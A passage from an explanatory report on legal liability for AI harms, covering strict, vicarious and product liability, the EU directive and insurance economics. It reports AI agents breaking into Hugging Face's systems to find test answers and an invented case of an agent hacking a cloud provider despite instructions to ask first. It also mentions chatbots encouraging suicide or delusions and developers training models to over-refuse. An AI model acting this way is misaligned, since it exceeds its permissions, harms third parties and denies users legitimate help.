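Others object that the claim about risk treats very different systems alike. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, observes that an AI-enabled treadmill is not as dangerous as an AI demolition robot. This is a good objection to strict liability for all AI, but Weil's proposal concerns frontier systems. Even among those, someone has to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks where a court would draw the line between a model that can attack infrastructure on its own, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple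 code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do and how good the reasons for releasing them are, which a negligence court would weigh anyway.

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but that may not make the activity uncommon under section 20. The commentary to that section treats the supply of electricity as common, although few companies do it, because nearly everyone is connected to the wires. A developer whose assistant has 200 million users could make the same argument. The argument would be less convincing for a model that has advanced hacking skills and is available only to selected security firms. But even those skills may not stay rare. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match his company's newest hacking model within 18 months. Strict liability under section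 20 could therefore disappear as a dangerous ability spreads, which is an awkward result.

The claim that developers are best placed to reduce the risk is the most persuasive of the three when the victims are not the developer's customers. Unhappy customers can switch to a rival product, but someone whose bank account is hacked has no such influence over the developer. Weil argues that making developers pay for harm gives them a reason to use what they know about their own models, including by adopting safety measures that no regulator has thought of.

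The case for strict liability is weaker when somebody else's decision caused the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email much more efficient, which also lets a criminal send malware to more people. The developer could prevent this only by making the tool worse for everybody. He also thinks the risks of general-purpose models would be hard to insure because the models have so many possible uses. According to IMDA, model developers shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about where it will be deployed, while the businesses that deploy it know the setting but have less control over its behaviour.

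### Who pays and who benefits

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, even though other people keep many of the benefits. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers earn the developer $30 million a year and save patients and their families $300 million. Despite every reasonable precaution, wrong answers also cause $40 million in injuries a year. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for those injuries and keeps offering medical answers. Under strict liability, it would lose $10 million a year, so it would withdraw a feature that does far more good than harm.

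Patients can also lose out if the developer keeps the feature but trains its model to refuse more questions about safe doses. The developer has a reason to do this, because it would pay damages if an answer led to an overdose but would earn very little from all the people helped by frank answers.

An old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. An English judge said much the same in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine. Weil similarly argues that if the benefits of AI exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue despite the liability, with customers paying higher prices. In the example, patients could pay an extra $10 million and still be far better off. This argument works well for paying customers, but not for relatives, employers and others who benefit without buying anything, or for users of a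 free service who would leave if they had to pay.

Weil proposes that governments subsidize those benefits, using grants, tax credits or prizes to reward the kinds of AI development that help other people, while still holding developers liable for the harm. In principle this solves the problem, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a model's answers. A developer that received $50 million for medical AI could keep the money and still block the risky answers. The government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, which he thinks no legislature is likely to attempt.

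The subsidy argument therefore looks weak for a general-purpose chatbot. It matters less for tests inside a laboratory, where few outsiders benefit immediately and a company can usually choose a safer way to run the experiment. Strict liability limited to agents that escape from tests would avoid much of Ramakrishnan's objection, though he raises a separate objection about companies that a catastrophe would bankrupt.

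Some defenders of strict liability do not rely on incentives. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people owe each other a kind of attention that a machine cannot give. Someone who hands a machine a task that calls for this attention has knowingly given up the ability to provide it, and should compensate anyone the machine hurts, even if using the machine was reasonable. The paper's examples are self-driving cars, robot journalists and facial recognition. Henderson doubts that any current theory of tort can justify one rule for AI and another for everything else. The argument from attention is more convincing against a newspaper that replaces its reporters with a model than against the model's developer, because the newspaper gave up the task.

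### Treating an agent as an employee

If a pizza company's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the company has to pay even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. This is vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. The employer's liability is strict, but it applies only if the employee committed a tort in the course of the job. Several scholars would apply the same rule to AI agents, with the user or the developer as the employer.

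The proposal has an advantage when an AI agent does something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it. If the law treated a fraudulent AI sales agent as an employee, its victim could sue for fraud without having to establish a duty of care, which negligence law usually denies for purely financial loss. The same reasoning might cover the Hugging Face intrusion. A human tester who broke into another company's systems to find the answers would almost certainly have acted unlawfully, and the break-in served the task the employer had set.

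An AI system cannot commit a tort, because the law imposes duties only on persons. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an essay from a legal think tank, compares two solutions to this problem. Under the Fictive Approach, a court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design works this way, and would let a court infer a guilty state of mind from the agent's conduct as it would from a human's. Under the Actual Approach, which the essay recommends, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

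The essay's main argument for actual duties is that AI agents will increasingly do things no human can. A jury may struggle to imagine a person who makes copies of himself, talks to hundreds of people at once and erases his own memory. This difficulty seems smaller for the wrongs that matter most here, because a jury can recognise a fraud or a break-in without a human equivalent for every step. Even if the agent had a formal duty, the jury would still have to decide what an agent with such abilities ought to have done.

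Carelessness by an AI system is harder to judge than fraud. Ramakrishnan notes that a model may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call unreasonable. A court could compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but that comparison stops working once nearly all doctors rely on the same model. If an AI system that runs an entire house accidentally burns it down, there may be no human worker to compare it with.

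He also shows that looking for fault in the model can distract a court from the developer's own fault. Suppose a chatbot says that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made up the answer, it resembles a careless adviser. If it copied the answer from a faulty database supplied by the developer, it may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability despite having chosen the database. The victim could still sue the developer for its own negligence.

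Vicarious liability, which comes from employment law, also has limits. An agent assigned to buy party supplies is probably acting outside its job if it defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation. Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the model is no longer working for its developer in any ordinary sense. And vicarious liability would not help strangers who each lost $5 through an agent's innocent mistake, because a human employee would not usually be liable for the same mistake.

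### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming its autonomy for the harm. Nonprofit lawyers have cited the statute against OpenAI.

AB 316 mainly stops a developer from arguing that an agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the injury. Many judges would probably have rejected that argument anyway. The law does not create strict liability, and it expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

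The boundary may prove hard to apply. OpenAI says that no human directed the Hugging Face intrusion. It cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the agents acted alone, but it could offer much the same facts as evidence that nobody foresaw the intrusion. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, summarises a model bill that combines a similar ban on the autonomy defence with strict liability for catastrophes. That combination would make most evidence about foresight irrelevant, whereas AB 316 alone does not.

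### Alice's agent

IMDA's working group compared negligence and strict liability by applying both to the same invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant that Company Y built on another developer's model. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. It needs her details, which are in a document hosted by Z, a cloud provider, but Z's service is down for maintenance.

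The agent hacks into Z, which causes more downtime and makes other customers' documents public. Identity thieves then use the leaked data. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the need to ask but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Z had taken standard security measures, and Y's terms of use made users responsible for whatever the agent did.

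The group expected a negligence claim to face difficulties at almost every stage. Under Singapore law, a duty of care requires a close enough relationship between the parties, and making Y protect everyone whose systems its agent might enter could amount to a duty to the whole world. The model developer could have trained the model to refuse illegal acts, and Y could have tested for them, but it was unclear how much testing was enough. Alice could hardly be expected to watch her assistant all night. The defendants also might not have been able to foresee that an agent would hack a cloud company to book a class, which could make the harm too remote. But the law generally requires them to foresee only the type of harm, not the exact way it happens, and some members thought everyone now knows that agents behave unpredictably. The group accepted that every firm might have taken reasonable care,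 which would leave Z and its customers without compensation.

Under strict liability, Z and the other victims could claim from any member of a fixed group, such as the model developer, Y and the deployer. The firms would then divide the bill according to their responsibility. That would spare the victims a technical dispute, though the firms might spend years on it. One suggestion was to make a single firm with enough money pay first and then recover the other firms' shares from them.

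Members who opposed strict liability worried that firms would face open-ended claims and that users would become careless. They also objected that it would treat developers that invest in safety the same as those that do not. But developers that invest in safety would have fewer accidents to pay for. If safeguards prevent nine out of ten break-ins, a developer that uses them pays for one break-in for every ten that a careless rival pays for.

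The worry about open-ended claims is more serious, and the group discussed several ways to address it: restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping damages, or covering only victims within a certain number of steps of the agent. If the limit were one step, Z could recover but the customers whose identities were stolen might not. Most members thought existing common law could handle many cases, and the paper recommends neither regime, but it does show that a legislature has to decide which losses count. Alice's agent caused only financial and digital harm, so the American rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers physical harm, would probably not compensate the agent's victims.

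### What a victim still has to prove

If a legislature made the developer strictly liable for this kind of injury, the 200 people still injured after the developer installed the filter would not have to prove fault, but that alone would not be enough for them to recover damages. There are now 20,200 injuries instead of 20,000, so the chance that the update caused any particular one is about 1 per cent. What the developer paid would therefore depend on the rule for causation.

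| | Causation must be more likely than not | Payment in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing, because the developer took reasonable care | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Strict liability | Nothing, because no victim can prove causation | $200 million, or about $9,900 for each of the 20,200 |

The victims need both changes. Even then, the developer would not install the full fix, because it would cost another $400 million to avoid $200 million in damages. It would pay the damages instead, whereas under negligence the victims bear the loss.

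Victims with $9,900 each at stake would still have to bring their claims together. Strict liability makes each claim cheaper, since nobody has to investigate whether the developer was careful. But it may also make some class actions harder to certify, because it removes a question that all the claimants usually share, which is whether the developer took reasonable care. Individual questions, such as what a chatbot told each user, then make up more of the case.

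Strict liability also leaves victims with the problems of identifying the developer and of collecting from one that cannot pay.

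## Product liability for AI systems

One form of liability without fault already applies to ordinary companies. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), William Greenman was shaping wood on a power tool when a piece flew out and hit him on the forehead. The Supreme Court of California let him recover from the manufacturer without proving that it had been careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes the court's reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, rather than people "who are powerless to protect themselves". Most other states adopted similar rules. How much these rules help people injured by an AI system depends on what makes a product defective and whether the system is a product.

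### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A product has a design defect if the maker built it as planned but the plan was dangerous. The third kind of defect is a failure to warn, where the product lacks a warning or instructions that would have made it reasonably safe.

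Only liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, a claimant alleging a design defect must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this as a move from strict liability towards negligence, and Ramakrishnan considers the rules on warnings close to negligence too.

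The hypothetical update illustrates how close the design-defect test is to negligence. The $500 million fix is a reasonable alternative design, so the update is defective without it. But if the developer had installed the $100 million filter, the full fix would no longer be worth its extra cost. The 200 people still injured would then have no design-defect claim, just as they would have no negligence claim.

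Product liability can be easier on claimants than negligence. Under California's model jury instruction, once a claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants when the developer holds most of the evidence. Commercial sellers further down the chain are also liable, so a company that builds a health app on someone else's defective model may have to pay even if it could not have discovered the defect.

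Claimants would prefer to allege a manufacturing defect, but software seldom has one because every copy is the same. A claimant could argue that the developer's published account of how its model should behave is the intended design, and that any answer that departs from it is a manufacturing defect. If accepted, this argument would make developers strictly liable for most malfunctions. A court would probably reply that training produced the answer and that every copy of the model has the same tendency to give it.

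### What consumers expect

Some states instead use the consumer-expectations test for design defects, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's highest court kept this test in 2015, rejecting the approach of the 1998 Restatement. California accepts either test, but allows the consumer-expectations test only where everyday experience is enough to judge the product.

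The Raine family relies on the consumer expectations test against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits flagrant behaviour. Hardly anyone expects a homework assistant to encourage suicide, and a jury can see that without expert testimony comparing training methods. The test is nearly useless for the hypothetical update, because ordinary users don't know whether to expect 10 or 11 injuries per 100,000 people.

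Judging a product's safety by what its users expect can work against people who never used it. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a fertiliser manufacturer. Their defective-product claim failed because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The woman who says that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's harassment could face the same problem. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes her allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". A user may expect and even want such a chatbot, but the woman he harasses did not choose it.

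### Whether software is a product

The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Software is hard to classify because it may perform a task, like a machine, or provide information, like a book.

Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher. Earlier decisions had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from photographs resembles both the encyclopedia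 and the chart.

Courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The federal judge overseeing the social media litigation decided in 2023 to examine each feature separately, and allowed product claims over some of them. In the parallel California cases, a state judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. The claims that reached a Los Angeles jury in 2026 therefore did not depend on Instagram being a product.

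Software companies have long disclaimed liability in their terms of use, and the newsletter Hyperdimensional credits this freedom with much of the industry's growth. It is therefore cautious about product liability for AI, and favors letting AI companies and their customers divide most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. That may suit a business that buys an AI service and can insure itself, but, as one reader objected, it does not settle what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract.

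### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the claimant's factual allegations were true.

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mainly to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. His parents noticed he was withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after the chatbot asked him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed a similar model.

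The companies argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Garcia's allegations concerned both the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Judge Anne Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. In her ruling of 21 May 2025, she treated the app as a product as far as the claims arose from its design, but not as far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

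Conway also allowed a claim for failure to warn. The companies objected that Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Conway found no rule requiring this, and it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger.

The claims against Google matter for other AI companies because Google did not sell the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied the app's specialised computing. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product, because Google's staff had researched the dangers of the earlier model. A cloud provider that only rents out standard servers would have a much better defence.

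Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Ramakrishnan reads it as a holding that chatbots are products. *The Listener's First Amendment* gives a narrower interpretation, that the ruling treated Character.AI as a product for the purpose of the motion. The narrower interpretation seems safer, since Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue. She dismissed the case without a trial in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

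Conway's distinction between design and content is difficult to apply to a chatbot. If a company trains a model to agree with its users, flattery is both part of the design and part of the content the model writes in each conversation. One workable approach would be to ask whether the claimant objects to a tendency that runs through many conversations or to a single idea in one of them. That would help victims of diffuse harm, because a rise in the injury rate across millions of users is evidence of a tendency.

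### The dispute since *Garcia*

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. In May 2026, Google asked a federal court in California to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). OpenAI made a similar argument in October in three Florida suits over the shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT was not a product, "much less a defective one", in Law360's words (*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

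The coordinated cases in San Francisco may produce a more influential answer. There were 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The National Law Review notes that the claimants call ChatGPT's habit of agreeing with users a "sycophantic design", so their complaint falls on the design side of Conway's line. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products.

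### One design, many victims

Product liability is well suited to diffuse harm in one important way. The invented developer gave the same update to all 200 million users, so the same evidence of a defective design applies to every victim, even though the developer could not have named any of them. American courts sometimes also let later claimants rely on an earlier finding against the same defendant. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court gave federal trial judges discretion to allow this. A judge may refuse if other juries have reached the opposite conclusion, and a finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

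Each claimant must still prove that the defect caused their harm. If a defective update has a relative risk of 1.1, the probability that it caused any one claimant's harm is 9 per cent, however many claimants share the evidence of the defect. American product liability also does not usually cover purely financial loss, so it does not help people who each lose $5.

Ramakrishnan also worries that the doctrine directs jurors to the wrong question. Developers discover much of a model's behaviour through training and testing rather than writing it line by line, so the real complaint may be that a company tested too little or employed too few people to watch for misuse. Asking the jury about "an alternative design" is a clumsy way to assess that complaint. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability for AI, replies that claimants can cite decisions about testing and training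 data as evidence of a defect. That works when better testing would have led to a different model, but not when the company gave a sound model to a customer it had reason to distrust.

Claimants can often plead negligence alongside product liability, but the two claims are not fully independent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury that found no defect in a car's design could not also find that the company had designed it negligently.

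### Models that nobody sold

Product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution, which probably includes offering a free chatbot to attract paying customers. But if thieves steal a model's weights, or a foreign government intercepts them on the way to an official test, the developer has not distributed anything to the public.

In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother. The man then attacks his brother. The brother has no product liability claim because the developer sold access to other models but never to this one. He might have had a claim if the model had been on sale.

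Whether publishing model weights counts as commercial distribution, and so falls under product liability, depends on the developer's motive. A company that releases weights to weaken a competitor or sell related services is arguably distributing a product commercially. A university that releases them for research probably isn't, although the danger to strangers may be the same. Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but this might also make a hobbyist liable for building a free app on a defective model. Negligence avoids this problem because it doesn't require a sale.

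### The EU's new directive

EU legislation has settled much of what American courts are still debating. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and its preamble names AI systems and covers software used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

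A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike the test in the fertiliser case, this one does not depend on the buyer's expectations. A court can also consider the product's ability to keep learning and the developer's continuing control over it. A developer that can still update its model may therefore be liable for a defect that appears after release, including one caused by failing to supply a necessary security update.

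The preamble also states that information is not a product, so the dispute over content may continue in Europe. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the claimant would have to argue that the fault lay in the AI system, not merely in the information.

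Claimants can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they use it only for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they never use professionally. Businesses cannot claim, so Hugging Face would have no case under the directive. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own to support a claim, which leaves out many small harms from automated decisions.

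| What happens | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A company's free chatbot injures a user | Probably applies if the chatbot is a product | Applies |
| A researcher publishes weights with no commercial purpose, and the model injures someone | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| A thief steals unreleased weights and uses them in an attack | Does not apply | Does not apply |
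| A company's internal agent injures a stranger | Does not apply | May apply if the company first used the agent commercially in the EU |
| An agent wrongly spends $5 of a user's money | Usually does not apply | Does not apply |

### Evidence and presumptions

The directive's biggest change for claimants is to make their claims easier to prove. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

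A court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In cases of great technical or scientific complexity, it must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant would face excessive difficulties proving it, even after disclosure, and shows that it is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

In the invented example, all 22,000 injuries are of the kind that the defective update causes, so every victim could invoke the presumption of causation. The developer would respond with its own figures showing that ten out of eleven victims would have been injured anyway, which should usually be enough to rebut the presumption. The presumption for complex cases would not help, because a 9 per cent chance that the update caused a given victim's injury is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. The new rules are most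 useful to someone who has a strong individual case but cannot examine how the model works.

Other parts of European law are more favourable to large groups. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), which concerned a pacemaker model with an abnormal risk of failure in some devices, the Court of Justice held that each device of that model could count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. The new directive also bars the caps that the 1985 directive let countries place on a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect. Germany's cap was €85 million, a small fraction of the harm in the invented example.

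Developers keep one significant defence, which is that they are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Countries may restrict it. AI developers will often want to use this defence because researchers understand AI models poorly. But a developer that skipped an available test could not rely on it, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew.

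### National laws and older products

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of its new Product Liability Act in September 2025. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so judges in a country that missed the deadline would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they could. The victim might have a claim against the state for the delay.

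The old rules also continue to govern products put on the market before the new ones apply. A model released in November 2026 would fall under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changed it could bring it under the new ones.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The directive could have helped claimants the product rules leave out, such as businesses and victims of discrimination, if national law already gave them a claim.

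The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the new product rules and the EU's AI Act, and the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden on companies. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal and was worried about a gap that the product rules do not fill. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects must still rely on national law and the AI Act, without the directive's proposed presumption of causation.

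## How liability changes a developer's conduct, and where it fails

The prospect of paying damages can change what a developer does before anyone is injured. Most economic analysis of this effect builds on the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), he compared how the two rules affect how much care a business takes and how much of a risky activity it does.

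### Care and activity

Suppose a developer rents out an AI agent by the task. Occasionally a task goes wrong and costs a stranger $1,000, and the developer can make this rarer by monitoring the agent. If *x* is the amount it spends on care per task, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident and *h* the harm, the best level of care is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

| Monitoring per task | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
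|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Basic, 10 cents | 1 in 5,000 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Intensive, 40 cents | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Basic monitoring has the lowest total cost, and both strict liability and negligence lead the developer to choose it. Under strict liability, the developer bears the total cost, so it chooses the option that minimizes it. Under negligence, a court that compared the same costs would treat basic monitoring as reasonable care. A developer that provided it would spend 10 cents and owe nothing, while one that skipped it would expect to pay $1 in damages.

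Under strict liability, the developer sells fewer tasks than under negligence. Suppose it could sell another 100 million tasks a year at 20 cents each, after spending 10 cents per task on monitoring. Under negligence it would sell them, because monitoring would be its only cost. But the tasks would also cause 20,000 accidents costing $20 million, which brings the total cost to $30 million for tasks worth $20 million. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the accidents too, so it would lose money on the tasks and not offer them.

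Ramakrishnan doubts that this distinction matters much for the decision to release a dangerous model, which a court could treat as a failure of care. He quotes Lord Reid's judgment in the House of Lords case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), which said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. He accepts that judges ignore some choices, such as a truck driver taking a longer, prettier route. The extra 100 million tasks are more like the truck driver's route than the cricket ground. A jury can decide whether a company should have released its agent, but is unlikely to decide whether it sold too many tasks.

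Courts also need less information under strict liability. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell explains that the court needs to know only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also determine the best level of care and what the defendant did. Some kinds of care are nearly impossible to check afterwards, such as how often a driver looked in the mirror or how attentively an engineer read an agent's logs. Only strict liability gives the developer a reason to take that kind of care.

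These results depend on strong assumptions. The 1980 article leaves out legal costs, and the basic model assumes that every victim recovers the full harm. The model also counts only the benefits to the business, so Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits to other people still applies. For diffuse harm, the assumption of full recovery is the least realistic. If only one victim in 20 recovers, a developer that skips monitoring expects to pay 5 cents per task instead of $1. Spending 10 cents on monitoring then makes no financial sense under either rule.

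### When the developer cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such a defendant treats any liability greater than its assets as if it were equal to them.

Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, however, it can lose no more than that, so its expected bill is only $100 million. It would release the model for a profit of $200 million, even though the release does five times as much expected harm. (Victims might not collect even the $100 billion, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out.)

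Developers also take less care, though the drop is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose an $80 million safeguard would halve the risk, and installing it would be enough for a court to consider the developer careful.

| | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer under strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
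| Developer under negligence | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

The safeguard is worth its price to a developer under negligence but not under strict liability. Ramakrishnan uses this result, which economists have known for decades, to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good safety practice offers some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyers can't make that argument, and he expects executives and programmers to listen to them less.

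The advantage of negligence is easily lost, though. If the developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a jury would find it careless even with the safeguard, its expected liability is $25 million. The safeguard then saves it only $75 million and is no longer worth buying. A safeguard costing $300 million would be well worth the price for everyone else, but the developer would not buy it under either rule.

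A developer that has already caused a disaster may take bigger risks in the race to build more capable AI. Ramakrishnan points out that while the lawsuits are pending, the developer has little left to lose from a second disaster and could survive by earning a great deal quickly.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A government could require the developer to insure against the full $1 trillion. A fair premium would be $1 billion without a safeguard and $500 million with one that halved the risk, so the developer would pay $300 million for such a safeguard. It would also cancel any release worth less than the premium and the safeguard combined.

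Compulsory insurance encourages a developer to be careful only if the insurer can tell how careful it is. If the insurer can't, it charges the same premium either way and pays for any disaster, so the developer has no financial reason to take care. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can then be worse than none, since an uninsured company at least risks losing its own assets. His example is a power company whose insurer cannot see how well it trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI insurer could check whether a developer hired outside testers, but would find it harder to judge whether its staff took the results seriously.

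Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models that have more dangerous abilities. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that a developer would then have to persuade an insurer, a more cautious decision-maker, to sell it an affordable policy before it could release a model. This would be particularly useful if the developer's own managers underestimated the danger.

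A minimum asset requirement avoids the problem of careless insured companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it keeps out businesses with little to lose, but also some that ought to operate. A small laboratory might be able to pay for the expected harm of its research but not for the worst possible accident. The requirement also doesn't improve the conduct of companies that already meet it. A $100 billion minimum would exclude every university without changing the conduct of the developer in the example.

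### What insurers cover

Businesses that use AI mostly rely on ordinary policies, such as general liability insurance for injuries to outsiders and professional liability insurance for bad advice or faulty work. Most insurers' policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over claims and that the market has no clear standard.

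Other insurers are excluding AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses excluding injuries arising from generative AI. By July, insurers appeared to be preparing for wider exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs. A small clinic that uses a medical chatbot could therefore have neither the insurance nor the assets to compensate an injured patient.

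Some specialist cover is available. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Insurers can measure this risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government action to build a larger market, mainly so that businesses will feel safe using AI.

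The insurance market is unlikely to be large enough to cover a catastrophe, and no insurer is going to sell a $1 trillion policy. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

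### Pools and public backstops

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The Act caps liability at the combined total, about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help after a worse accident, but not to pay any particular sum. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap lets victims receive compensation quickly but does not limit the harm an accident could do.

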